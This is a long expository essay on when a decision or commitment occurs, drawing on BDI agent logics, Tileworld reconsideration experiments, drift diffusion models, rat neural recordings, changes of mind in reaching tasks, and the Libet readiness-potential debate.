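"Intention Is Choice with Commitment" uses a household robot called Willie to show why an agent needs rules for when to drop a goal. Willie's owner asks for a beer, and Willie agrees but doesn't bring it. Willie explains that it intended to bring the beer but then decided to do something else. The manufacturer makes the robot more committed, and now it brings the beer even after the owner has said never mind. After another repair, the owner asks for the last bottle in the house. Willie fetches it, smashes it on the way back and rolls off. The robot is then free to drop the goal, because its rule lets it abandon impossible goals and doesn't prevent it from making them impossible.

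Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, built a logic for comparing several such rules. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. They represent the future as a tree, with a branch for each possible course of events. The agent's beliefs determine which trees it thinks possible. Its goals determine which branches of those trees it wants, and its intentions determine which of the wanted branches it has committed itself to trying to bring about. The agent need not intend everything that it expects to happen on those branches. Someone can intend to have a tooth filled, and be sure that it will hurt, without intending the pain.

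They distinguish three kinds of commitment, which Agent Communications Vault's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, a set of online notes, summarises compactly. Leaving out the branching, and writing p for the goal, the rules are:

Blind: INTEND(p) until BEL(p)

Single-minded: INTEND(p) until BEL(p) or not BEL(p is achievable)

Open-minded: INTEND(p) until BEL(p) or not GOAL(p)

BEL(p) means that the agent believes it has achieved p, and GOAL(p) means that p is still one of its goals. The open-minded rule also covers impossible goals, because Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable. If it stops believing that a goal is achievable, it has to drop both the goal and the intention. In their use of "until", unlike the everyday one, the event that ends the intention may never happen, so a blindly committed agent with an impossible goal can keep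 the intention forever.

Suppose that at nine o'clock Willie's owner asks for a beer, and the robot plans to go to the kitchen, open the fridge and bring back a bottle. Assume its goal is for the owner to have a beer, and that it keeps this goal only as long as the owner wants one.

| What happens next | Blind robot | Single-minded robot | Open-minded robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| It hands over the beer | Drops the intention | Drops the intention | Drops the intention |
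| It learns that there is no beer to be had | Keeps trying | Gives up | Gives up |
| The owner says "never mind" | Brings the beer | Brings the beer | Gives up |

All three robots form the intention at nine o'clock, and their rules differ only over when it may end. On an evening when the fridge is full and the owner stays thirsty, all three do the same thing, so an observer could not tell them apart. Most people are presumably open-minded about most of their plans. The woman would not insist on starting the first job if she had stopped wanting it, unless she had resolved to start it even then.

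### How often to reconsider in a changing world

The three rules determine when an agent must or may drop a commitment, but not how often it should check whether to do so. An agent can't think about everything at every moment, but if it never checks, it will miss better opportunities. Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed a design for artificial agents that handles this with a filter. By default, the agent ignores any option that conflicts with its plans, but a second component, the filter override, lets some of those options through to be weighed.

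In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani stresses that letting an option through means reconsidering the plan, not yet revising it. In his example, a person has booked a train and a hotel in New York to see a Broadway musical, then hears that a favourite artist will soon play near Washington. The news may reopen the question, and she may think it over and still go to New York. Under the closure criterion, the question would then have to count as reopened for a time, even though her choice never changed.

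The override, which checks whether to reconsider, also has to take less work than full deliberation. Otherwise the agent might as well deliberate from scratch every time. Because a simpler check can't always predict what deliberation would conclude, the agent will sometimes reconsider unnecessarily and sometimes miss a better option.

Pollack and Marc Ringuette tested the idea in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes while new holes keep appearing. Their agent reconsidered its target only when

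points for the new hole − points for the current hole > v,

where v is a number that the experimenter sets. If v is 20 and the agent is heading for a 50-point hole, it will ignore a new hole worth 60 and reopen the question for one worth 80. At a v of minus infinity, it considers everything. The higher v is, the more the agent resists reconsideration.

Kinny and Georgeff's *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) used a variant of Tileworld to study how often an agent should reconsider, with policies that depended only on time. As Cariani describes the work, a cautious agent deliberated afresh at every tick of the clock, and a second kind did so after a fixed number of ticks. A third kind, which Kinny and Georgeff called bold and Cariani would rather call stubborn, never reconsidered until it had finished with its current target. The stubborn agents did better when the world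 changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering, but the cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

Cariani finds purely time-based policies too crude, since a sensible agent responds to what has changed rather than to how much time has passed. Martijn Schut and colleagues later tried a rule that partly accounts for change. Their agent divides its average distance from the places on the grid by its estimate of how many holes have appeared since it last deliberated. If the result is greater than the number of steps to its current target, it carries on. Suppose an agent is six steps from its target and its average distance is twelve. With one new hole, the result is twelve and the agent carries on; with four, the result is three and it deliberates again. As Cariani observes, the rule doesn't account for how much the new holes are worth. He proposes instead that an agent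 should reconsider whenever an incompatible option is good enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort, such as price or distance.

Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agent is a problem for a strict closure criterion because it reconsiders at every tick, yet still picks a target, moves towards it and, in a fast world, outscores its rivals. If deciding requires an end to reconsideration, this agent doesn't decide on anything until it arrives. In a slow world, it might choose the same target a hundred times in a row and walk straight to it. It seems odd to deny that such an agent had settled on going there, though one could say that it merely follows whichever option looks best at the moment. How often an agent reopens a question depends partly on how much time and effort thinking takes, and a person with time to spare may keep checking a choice she doesn't seriously doubt.

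### Where to put the cut-off

People's resistance to reconsidering comes in degrees, just as the parameter v can take any value. Suppose that on Wednesday the woman would start comparing the jobs again if the rival firm raised its offer by 5 per cent. On Thursday, after she has given notice on her flat, it would take 15 per cent. By Friday morning she has hired a van, and it would take 40 per cent. Bratman's account explains why the figure rises, since each new arrangement makes it harder to go back. She decided on Thursday if being settled means ignoring a rise of 10 per cent, but on Friday if it means ignoring 30 per cent, and nothing in her psychology makes either figure the correct one.

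Many useful distinctions have no sharp boundary, and a cut-off can be reasonable for a given purpose. Her friend, who is about to rent out the spare room, needs to know whether she would turn down the kind of offer the rival firm is likely to make this week. If the rival never raises an offer by more than 10 per cent, she is settled enough by Thursday for the friend to act. A colleague who wants to know whether she is still open to persuasion might choose a lower figure. The closure criterion works for both of them, provided each states what the choice has to withstand.

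Money may also be the wrong measure of how settled she is. She might ignore any rise in pay but reopen the question at once if she heard that her sister was moving to the other city. How firm a choice is can depend on the kind of reason against it, so there may be no single answer to how settled she is, even on a given day.

### A choice that lasts one night

The other difficulty is that resistance shows only over time. Suppose the woman stops comparing the jobs on Wednesday evening but takes the lists out again on Thursday morning. She may have decided on Wednesday and reconsidered on Thursday, or she may only have taken a break from an open question. Her behaviour on Wednesday evening fits both. On Mele's view, there is a fact about which happened, because she either formed an intention or did not. Someone who defines deciding by lasting resistance seems forced to let Thursday's events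 determine whether she decided on Wednesday.

A gap in the pursuit of a goal doesn't show whether a person is still settled on it either. Moshontz and Hoyle (2020) point out in *Resisting, Recognizing, and Returning* that people pause and resume many everyday goals, and that persistence depends on more than willpower and motivation. Someone who does nothing about the new job for two days may have forgotten or been busy, and may still be settled on taking it.

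The best reply is that settledness is a disposition, as Bratman's definition already implies. A glass can be fragile for an hour without anyone knocking it, and can stop being fragile if someone melts it down. Likewise, the woman can be settled for a single night, because ordinary doubts and small improvements in the other offer would not have reopened the question that night. She can have been settled even though a strong enough reason overturned her choice the next day. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, which reviews Bratman's later essays, says that in his view a person who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up, which allows that she may have one.

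So it matters why she took the lists out on Thursday morning. If the first firm had written overnight to cut the salary by a third, we learn little about whether she was settled on Wednesday, since even a firmly settled person would have reconsidered. If nothing had happened and she just felt like going through it once more, it is more likely that she had never settled the question. This is evidence but not proof, because her resistance to reconsidering could have been real on Wednesday and worn off by itself.

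The reply also risks being too easy. Bratman lets an intention give way to a relevant change of desire, and almost any change of mind can be described as one. If waking up less keen on the first job counts as a special reason, then no choice, however quickly dropped, could show that the person had been unsettled. The account therefore needs some limit on which changes count. Unlike most ordinary intentions, a resolution comes with at least part of that limit, because the person has said in advance, if only to herself, which feelings she means to ignore.

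The reply depends on what would have happened, so nobody can check it fully in the woman's case. There was only one Wednesday night, and her sister did not phone. Simulated agents are easier to test, because an experimenter can save a Tileworld agent's state partway to a hole, restart it from that point many times, and offer it a different new hole on each run. The runs show how good a new hole has to be before the agent stops to deliberate.

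## The point at which new evidence stops changing a choice

Researchers can measure when an animal's choice meets the evidence criterion by having the animal make the same kind of choice thousands of times, varying the evidence at random, and working out which parts of it affected the result. They can do this even though they can't save and restart an animal's state, as they can with a Tileworld agent. Researchers now apply this criterion to language models' chains of thought, but they first worked it out for much simpler choices, such as whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right.

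### Adding up evidence until there is enough

Suppose someone draws balls from one of two urns, putting each one back, to work out which urn it is. In one urn, 60 per cent of the balls are red and the rest are blue, and in the other the proportions are reversed. Each red ball multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red urn by 1.5, and each blue ball divides them by 1.5. So she can keep a running total, adding one for red and subtracting one for blue, and stop when it reaches +4 or −4. At +4 the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of the mostly red urn, whether she has drawn four balls or forty. She will be right about 84 per cent of the time and will need about 13 draws on average. Statisticians have proved that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer draws on average.

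The drift diffusion model applies this idea to evidence that arrives continuously. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, set out the mathematics. The running total starts at zero. In each short interval dt it changes by m·dt, where the drift m is the average strength of the evidence, plus a random amount with standard deviation s√dt, where s is the size of the noise. The decision comes when the total reaches either +B or −B. If m is positive, +B is the right answer, and

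probability of a correct choice = 1 / (1 + exp(−2mB/s²))

mean decision time = (B/m) · tanh(mB/s²)

The table shows results for m = 0.5 and s = 1, with times in seconds. In the last column, m is zero, so the mean time is B²/s².

| Bound B | Correct choices | Mean decision time | Mean decision time if m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 88% | 3.05 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 95% | 5.43 | 9.00 |

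Raising the bound from 1 to 2 increases accuracy by 15 percentage points but more than triples the decision time. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds another 2.4 seconds and increases accuracy by only 7 points. The bound represents how much evidence a person requires, which may vary with how rushed she is, and the drift represents how good the evidence is.

When m is zero there is nothing to detect, but the noise will still eventually carry the total to one of the bounds, so a person who works this way will commit to an answer that no evidence supports. With a bound of 1, more than a quarter of her choices are wrong, and in the model she stops taking in evidence after a wrong choice just as she does after a correct one.

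Reaching the bound counts as commitment because of the model's assumption that later evidence has no effect. In a version without this assumption, an experimenter asks for an answer at a fixed time, and the person reports whichever side the total then favours. With the same drift and noise, someone who has to answer after 3.05 seconds will be right about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for someone who stops when she has enough evidence and takes 3.05 seconds on average. The person who has to wait for the question has not decided before it arrives, since the last piece of evidence could still change which side the total favours. Experiments have to establish whether real animals and people have a bound in such cases.

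### Looking for the moment in a rat's brain

If participants respond as soon as they have decided, researchers can estimate the time of the decision from the start of the movement. This doesn't work when an animal has to wait before responding, because it may have decided long before it moves. In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the time of commitment in rats that had to wait.

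In their task, a rat puts its nose into a central port and keeps it there for 1.5 seconds. During the last 0.2 to 1 second of that period, it hears clicks from speakers on its left and right. The speakers together produce about 40 clicks a second, in a ratio that ranges from 39:1 on the easiest trials to 26:14 on the hardest. When the sound stops, the rat can turn to a port on either side, and it gets water if it picks the side that played more clicks. Because the clicks come at random times, the researchers can compare brain activity just after a click with activity in the gaps, and so separate the effect of the evidence from what the brain does without any.

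The researchers recorded from 12 rats, using probes that picked up hundreds of neurons at a time in six regions of the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain. They used a deep-learning method to summarise the neurons' joint activity as a point moving across a plane. The method used the neurons' spikes (their electrical pulses) and the times of the clicks, but not the rats' choices. It did not assume a bound.

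On a typical trial, the point moved in two phases. At first, left clicks pushed it one way and right clicks the other, and it moved little between clicks. Later, the clicks had hardly any effect, and the point kept moving by itself in a new direction, roughly at right angles to the old one. Luo and colleagues propose that the rat commits to a choice when the first phase changes to the second.

To date that moment on single trials, they built a simpler model by adding one feature to the drift diffusion model. Each neuron has two weights linking its firing to the running total, one that applies before the total reaches the bound and another that applies afterwards. A neuron with equal weights ramps up and then levels off. A neuron whose first weight is close to zero shows little sign of the choice until the total reaches the bound, and then changes abruptly. Since all the neurons switch weights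 at once, a recording of many of them can show when the total reached the bound. The researchers fitted the model to each session and calculated the probability that the total had reached a bound, given the clicks, the spikes and the rat's choice. They took the time of commitment to be when that probability rose above 0.8.

These times varied widely relative to both the start of the clicks and the rat's movement, and some came a second or more before the movement.

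### Whether later clicks still count

If the inferred time is the time of commitment, clicks before it should affect the rat's choice and clicks after it should not. Luo and colleagues tested this on the 9,397 trials, out of 55,057, where the inferred time came at least 0.2 seconds after the sound began and at least 0.2 seconds before it ended. They lined these trials up by the inferred time and estimated how much the clicks at each point had influenced the choice. Clicks influenced the choice up to the inferred time, and their influence dropped to zero immediately afterwards.

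This drop shows up only when the trials are lined up this way. Suppose a rat commits at 0.3 seconds on half its trials and at 0.7 seconds on the rest. If researchers average the trials by the clock, a click at 0.5 seconds will seem to have half its full influence, although on any single trial it counted either fully or not at all. When Luo and colleagues lined up their trials by the start of the sound, they saw only a smooth curve, as earlier studies had.

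Two other results fit the prediction. The method detected a time of commitment more often when the evidence was strong, as one would expect if strong evidence brings the total to the bound sooner. The rats were also less accurate on trials where it detected none, which makes sense if, on many of those trials, noise had counteracted the evidence and kept the total from reaching the bound.

The main test is not fully independent of the model, however. The researchers inferred each commitment time partly from the clicks and the choice, using a model in which clicks after the bound make no difference, so the method may favour times at which the prediction holds. This is less worrying because the spikes make the estimated times far more precise than the clicks and the choice alone could, and because the earlier analysis found the change of phase without using the choices. The case is good, but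 it would be stronger if the researchers had dated the commitments from the spikes alone.

The test also doesn't explain why the later clicks have no effect. The rat may have stopped listening, or it may have heard them without changing its choice. And because the clicks after the inferred time came from the same streams as before, the experiment doesn't show whether a sudden burst of forty clicks on the other side would have changed the rat's choice. Similarly, the woman with two job offers might ignore a small increase from the rival firm but reconsider after a large one.

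### Preparing a movement before deciding

Luo and colleagues argue that the commitment they identified is different from the start of movement preparation. In tasks like theirs, animals often begin preparing a movement before the sound starts, because of what happened on earlier trials. A rat that is preparing to turn left can still turn right if it then hears more clicks on the right. The start of preparation therefore does not show that new evidence has stopped affecting the choice.

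The timing supports them, because in their recordings activity related to the coming movement began well before the inferred time of commitment. Dating the decision by the first sign of preparation would therefore put it too early, and dating it by the movement would put it too late, on some trials by a second or more. The same caution applies to the readiness potential, a slow build-up of brain activity before voluntary movements.

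### Trials without a date

The method found a time of commitment on only 34.7 per cent of trials. It may have missed some on the other trials, since the researchers chose the threshold of 0.8 to balance finding more commitment times against finding reliable ones. But the fitted model predicted that the method would find them more often than it did, so the model does not match the rats perfectly.

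On other trials there may have been no commitment. In the model, a rat whose total is still between the bounds when the sound stops turns to whichever side the total favours. On such a trial the last click could have changed the choice. No click changes it after that, but only because there are no more clicks, and it would be odd to count this as deciding. Similarly, if the rival firm stopped writing to the woman, its silence would not show that she had settled on the first job. The evidence criterion has to depend on what further evidence would have done, even when none is coming.

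There is also some disagreement about whether the bound exists. Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues (2022), in *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields*, note that when earlier researchers fitted an accumulation model to rats' choices in a click task, without neural data, the best value for the bound was effectively infinite. This would mean the rats never stopped using new evidence. Both results could be right if rats reach the bound on only a minority of trials, and often late in the sound, because a model without a bound would then predict their choices almost as well. In that case, though, nearly all the evidence for a bound comes from the neural recordings and the model used to interpret them.

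The task is also much simpler than most decisions people care about. The rat has to choose, one side is correct, and all the evidence is of one kind. The woman could turn down both jobs, and there may be no correct answer. She also can't add a salary to a ten-minute walk from her sister's house until she has settled how much each matters to her, which is part of her deliberation. Luo and colleagues limit their proposal to decisions that take between a few hundred milliseconds and a few seconds. Nobody knows whether a week of thinking about jobs ends in a similar switch.

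### Reversing a choice in mid-movement

People sometimes reverse a choice they have already begun to carry out. In an experiment reported in *Changes of mind in decision-making* (Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues, 2009), three participants watched a cloud of moving dots, some of which drifted together to the left or right while the rest jumped about at random. They reported the direction by moving a handle about 20 centimetres to a target on the left or right. The dots vanished as soon as the hand left its starting position, so participants saw no new evidence while moving.

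On most trials, participants moved their hand straight to a target, but on some they started towards one target and then curved to the other. Most of these reversals corrected a mistake, and all three participants' final choices were more accurate than their first movements.

Participants could correct themselves using information that arrived too late for their first choice, according to Resulaj and colleagues. The brain takes time to process what the eyes see, and more time to turn a choice into a movement. Resulaj and colleagues estimated the total delay at 300 to 400 milliseconds. The dots that a participant saw in the last third of a second before moving therefore could not affect the first choice, but could still affect what the hand did next.

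They checked this against the motion of the dots, which by chance was stronger in one direction or the other from moment to moment. Fluctuations early in a trial tended to agree with the first choice, while those in the last few hundred milliseconds had little connection with that choice. But when participants reversed their choice, the late fluctuations tended to favour the final one. This counts against the idea that participants were only remembering the earlier dots differently, or had known the answer all along and moved the wrong way by accident.

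The researchers extended the drift diffusion model to explain the reversals. In the extended model, the total evidence keeps changing after it reaches the first bound, as the remaining evidence comes in. If the total reaches a second bound on the other side of zero before a deadline, the participant switches. Otherwise, the first choice stands.

No new evidence appeared on the screen after the movement began, yet the choice changed. When the movement began, the last third of a second of evidence had not yet reached the participant's decision process. Anyone using the evidence criterion therefore has to count evidence from when the agent can use it, not from when it appears.

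Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, found that participants in a similar task sometimes reversed their first decision even when no additional evidence followed it. Most of these reversals came on trials where the participant had been slow to make the first decision, unlike in earlier studies, which suggests a different mechanism. Because reversals can happen without new evidence, the criterion has to mention further reasoning as well as further evidence.

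### Rats that keep their options open

Changes of mind should be more common when the environment keeps changing. Boyd-Meredith and colleagues trained five rats on a version of the click task in which the side with the higher click rate could switch during the sound. At any moment one speaker produced about 38 clicks a second and the other about 2, and these rates swapped sides at random, once a second on average. The sound lasted between half a second and two seconds, and the rat got water for choosing the side with the higher rate at the end. About two-thirds of trials included at least one switch.

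Old clicks are a poor guide in this task, and the rats gave more weight to recent ones. The model the researchers fitted to the rats' choices gradually discounts older evidence and has no bound, so a new click can change the favoured side at any point until the sound stops. The researchers used the model to predict when each rat's running total had crossed from favouring one side to the other. They called these crossings changes of mind, but meant only a change in the "provisional decision", the choice that the evidence so far supported.

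Neurons in the frontal orienting fields, a region that helps rats prepare to turn, shifted their firing to match the new side within about a tenth of a second of a predicted change. Their firing followed the predicted changes more closely than it followed the actual switches between the speakers, so the neurons were probably tracking the accumulated evidence and not just the latest clicks.

The rats did not move during the sound, so their changes of mind were inferred from a model rather than observed, though the recordings support the inference. In that model, a rat does not commit to a side until the sound stops, however strongly it favours one beforehand. Staying uncommitted is sensible when the answer may change at any moment, as it was for Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents.

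### Whether a reversal undoes a commitment

These rats seem never to have committed to the sides they favoured along the way. The people who reversed a hand movement are harder to classify. Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014), in *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, describe such a person as revising an action after committing to it. On that description, reaching the first bound was a commitment, and later evidence undid it. But the reversal could also show that the person had never committed.

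The values Resulaj and colleagues fitted to their participants help decide between these descriptions. For one participant, the first bounds were at +13.2 and −13.2 in the model's units. Just before the total reached the upper bound, it would have had to fall by about 26.4 to produce the opposite choice. Just after, a fall of 23.3 was enough for a reversal. The other two participants show the same pattern. Starting to move therefore made the choice no harder to overturn with evidence, and if anything slightly easier. The choice was protected because only about a third of a second of evidence remained.

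By the evidence criterion, reaching the first bound was not a commitment, even on trials where the hand went straight to its target. The second bound was there on those trials too, and strong enough late evidence would have reversed the choice. Whether the hand went straight or curved depended on evidence that participants had yet to process when they made the first choice, so that choice was no more a decision on straight trials than on curved ones. On this criterion, they decided only when the total reached the second bound or the deadline passed.

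The intention criterion allows a different answer. Someone who moves her hand to the left on purpose has presumably formed an intention to go left. If she then turns right, she has replaced one intention with another, and on Mele's view the first decision was real even if it lasted only a third of a second. One could object that she never intended to reach the left target. She may have set off in the more likely direction to save time, meaning to steer towards whichever target turned out to be correct.

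In a second experiment by Resulaj and colleagues, participants had to start moving on a beep, whether or not they were ready. In the researchers' model of this experiment, the total evidence can't be reversed once it reaches a bound, so changes of mind occur only when the beep comes first. The initial movement on those trials is a guess made under pressure, and turning away from it doesn't reverse a decision.

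*Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* (2025) reports that patients who indicated their choices with a computer mouse changed direction on about 10 per cent of trials, although nothing made them hurry. The paper concludes that the first movement reflected a genuine decision. This is plausible, but the patients could still see the evidence after they started moving, and changing direction with a mouse takes little effort, so they may have started before they had decided.

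The effort needed to correct a choice seems to matter. Burk and colleagues found that physical effort alters changes of mind. In *Changes of Mind after Movement Onset*, Cos, Pezzulo and Cisek (2021) disturbed people's arms while they were reaching for a target and found that such changes depend on the state of the motor system. So the first movement is weaker evidence of a decision when it is easy to reverse, since a participant who had to drag a heavy weight would have more reason to wait until she was sure.

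Luo and colleagues' method, in its present form, can't show whether a rat can reverse a commitment. In their model, once the running total of evidence reaches a bound, it stays there until the end of the trial, and the rat's choice has to match that bound. If a rat committed to the left and then switched to the right, the model could not record the first commitment. It would either estimate the time of a later commitment to the right or detect no commitment.

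But their test suggests what an undone commitment would look like. Clicks would affect the choice for a while, stop affecting it, and then affect it again before the rat changed sides. The reversals that Resulaj and colleagues observed do not fit this pattern, because in their model the evidence keeps affecting the decision between the first choice and the reversal.

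## Awareness of deciding and the last moment an action can be stopped

Experimenters have to infer from a rat's neural activity and behaviour when it committed to a choice, but they can ask a person when she decided. Under the awareness criterion, an accurate answer gives the time of the decision. In the best-known attempt to measure that time, the physiologist Benjamin Libet compared when people felt they wanted to move with when their brains began preparing the movement.

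### Libet's clock

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) had each participant watch a spot of light travel round the edge of a small round screen. The spot moved like the second hand of a clock but completed a circle in 2.56 seconds instead of 60, so each "second" on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds. The participant let the spot go round once and then quickly flexed her fingers or wrist whenever she felt like it. In most sessions the experimenters encouraged her to let the urge to move appear by itself, without planning. A few seconds after each movement, she reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move.

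Electrodes on her forearm recorded when the muscle became active, which the researchers treated as time zero. Electrodes on her scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage over the brain areas that control movement. Other brain activity hides this signal on a single trial, so the researchers lined up forty trials by the start of muscle activity and averaged them. The table gives the averages from five students.

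| Event | Time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, in series with some movements planned ahead | 1,025 ms |
| Readiness potential begins, in most series with no planning | 535 ms |
| Participant is aware of wanting to move | 204 ms |
| Participant is aware of moving | 86 ms |

To check how accurately people could use the clock, the researchers delivered faint pulses to the skin at unpredictable times and asked participants when they had felt them. The reported times were on average 47 milliseconds too early. Correcting for this error puts awareness of wanting to move at about 150 milliseconds before the muscle became active. With or without the correction, the readiness potential began before this awareness, by about a third of a second or more in most series. In 26 of the 36 series that the researchers examined trial by trial, none of the forty reported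 times fell before the average start of the readiness potential.

Later experiments mostly agree. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) describes a meta-analysis by Braun and colleagues in which the build-up preceded the reported intention by 479 milliseconds on average. That figure comes from only six published studies, compared with 33 for the time of the reported intention alone.

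### Whether the brain decides first

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain "decides" to start the movement, or at least to prepare it, before the person is aware of any decision. The order seemed to matter a great deal for free will because, as explained in an exchange between Haggard and Libet, a conscious intention could have caused the build-up of brain activity if it came first, but must be a consequence of brain activity if it came afterwards. If this is right, the awareness criterion dates decisions too late, because the brain has already made a decision by the time the person becomes aware of it.

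This conclusion follows only if the start of the readiness potential is the decision. It could instead reflect an urge, or preparation for a movement the person has not yet decided to make. On Mele's account, only forming the intention counts as deciding. The participants' reports support distinguishing the urge from the decision, since they sometimes felt an urge, let it pass without moving, and waited for another.

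Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed a more radical alternative in 2012. In their model, the average shows a build-up even though nothing in the brain starts one. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly, adding one for heads and subtracting one for tails, and stops when the total first reaches +4. The last two tosses are always heads, because the total has to go from 2 to 3 to 4, and heads are also more common than tails just before that. If she repeated this many times, lined up the runs by their final toss and averaged the totals, the average would climb steadily although the coin is fair, as though something had begun pushing the total upwards several tosses before the end.

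Schurger and colleagues apply the same idea to movement with an equation related to the drift diffusion model:

du = (I − ku)dt + cξ√dt

Here u is a running total of brain activity, and I is a weak, constant push that comes from knowing one is supposed to move at some point. The total leaks away at a rate k, and the last term adds random noise of size c, with ξ drawn anew at each step. The push and the leak balance when u equals I/k. If I is 0.1 and k is 0.5, the total hovers around 0.2. The person moves when the total reaches a threshold, say 0.3, which it does only when noise raises it that far. Researchers average only the recordings that ended in a movement, so they see only the upward fluctuations that reached the threshold.

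Libet and colleagues had already considered a model of roughly this kind. They replied that something would still have to shift the random activity at the start of the build-up, so the brain would have begun the act unconsciously. This reply fails because, as the coin example shows, the average can climb even if nothing changed when the climb began.

In Schurger's model, the threshold crossing is the best candidate for the decision. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* puts the crossing roughly 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people report becoming aware of their decision.

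The researchers tested the model by playing clicks at random times while people waited to move, and having them press a button as fast as they could after each click. When people responded unusually fast, their brain activity had already been drifting in the direction of the readiness potential before the click. Because the clicks were unpredictable, this drift could not have been preparation to respond to them. It seems that the activity happened to be near the threshold, so a small increase was enough to reach it. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, later added a second, slightly lower threshold, and crossing it signals a coming movement. If activity climbs slowly, it passes the lower threshold well before the upper one, so people who wait longer should report feeling the urge longer before they move, and they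 did.

Neither result proves that the brain works this way, and some recordings give more support to Libet's view. Fried and colleagues recorded single neurons in patients who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their epilepsy. They could use the activity of a group of neurons in an area involved in planning movement to predict, on individual trials, that a decision was coming. These predictions were more than 80 per cent accurate half a second before the patient reported the decision. An unconscious decision would explain this, but so would a total that is already close to its threshold and will probably cross it soon.

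The accounts are also hard to separate by asking people to control the signal. In *Suppress Me if You Can*, Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues (2021) gave 19 people a score after each of several hundred pedal presses, showing how large their readiness potential had been, and challenged them to make it smaller. The researchers found no evidence that anyone could. People would be unable to suppress the signal whether it is a stage that the brain has to go through or a by-product of how random activity triggers movement.

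### Predicting a choice seconds ahead

Libet's participants chose only when to move. In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues asked whether brain activity could also reveal which of two movements a person would make. Participants lay in a scanner that measures changes in blood oxygen, and pressed a button with the left or right hand whenever they liked. A screen showed a new letter every half-second, and afterwards participants said which letter had been showing when they made their choice.

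Activity at the front of the brain and in the parietal cortex predicted the choice seven seconds before the button press. Because blood oxygen lags behind neural activity, the researchers estimated that this activity actually came about ten seconds before the press. The participants thought they had decided about one second before moving.

However, Liljenström (2021) points out in *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* that the best predictions were right only about 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Suppose the choice had been fixed ten seconds ahead on one trial in five and completely open on the rest. A perfect reader of the fixed choices would then score 60 per cent, by getting those 20 trials in a hundred right and guessing half of the other 80 correctly. A slight leaning towards one hand on every trial would produce the same score. Such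 a leaning is not a decision, and neither is the woman's habit of picking the safer option.

### Decisions that matter

In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared deliberate choices that had consequences with arbitrary ones that make no difference to anyone, such as whether to flex a wrist now or two seconds later. Participants pressed a button to choose between two charities. In some parts of the experiment, their choice could send a large donation to the charity they picked. In others, both charities would receive the same amount whatever they chose. Maoz and colleagues found a readiness potential before the arbitrary choices but almost none before the deliberate ones.

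This fits Schurger's model well. Random activity may have to settle the matter when someone has no reason to prefer one option or moment, but not when she has one. The lack of a readiness potential also suggests that we can learn little from Libet's results about how people choose a job. Libet and colleagues themselves wrote that their evidence did not rule out conscious control where a person deliberates before acting. Still, other unconscious activity could precede a deliberate choice without showing up in the readiness potential, so the experiment doesn't show that people are aware of such decisions from the start.

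Even for wrist movements, planning may explain part of the gap. Liljenström notes that participants knew they would have to move soon, and may not have remembered or admitted every plan. He points to five of Libet's 37 series in which the build-up began only 270 milliseconds before movement, nearly as late as the awareness of wanting to move. But Libet's team also timed the build-up from the point when 90 per cent of the signal was still to come, and by that measure it began about a third of a second before awareness in those five series.

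### Whether people know when they decided

In Libet's own data, participants reported moving 86 milliseconds before their muscles became active, so their reports from the clock did not simply record when events happened.

In 2009, William Banks and Eve Isham tested whether people work out the time of an intention after they act. Participants pressed a button that they couldn't feel click, and a beep sounded between 5 and 60 milliseconds later. The later the beep came, the later they said they had formed the intention to press. In a second experiment, participants watched their hand on video delayed by 120 milliseconds, and placed their intention 44 milliseconds later than without the delay. The beep and the delayed video both came after the intention, so neither could have changed when it was formed.

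Lau and colleagues found a similar effect by stimulating a movement-planning area of the brain with a magnetic pulse. A pulse 200 milliseconds after the movement shifted the reported time of the intention 16 milliseconds earlier. In the meta-analysis by Braun and colleagues, asking about an "urge" instead of an "intention" lengthened the interval between the reported intention and the reported movement by 28 milliseconds.

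These shifts are much smaller than the gap between the readiness potential and the reported intention, so they do not overturn the order that Libet found. They are a bigger problem for the awareness criterion, because if a beep can change when a person thinks she decided, she is at least partly inferring the time from what happened next. An error of a few hundredths of a second would not matter for the woman's job offer, but she may make larger errors in the same way. If she remembers telling her mother the news on Thursday, she may infer that she decided that morning.

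In an experiment published in 2008, Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett timed intentions without using the clock. Participants moved as soon as they thought of moving, while tones sounded at random times. If they already intended to move when a tone sounded, they had to cancel the movement; otherwise they ignored the tone. The researchers plotted how long before each movement the ignored tones had sounded, and found a gap where tones had made people cancel. The gap began on average 1.42 seconds before movement, and the researchers took this as the earliest time people could detect their own intention.

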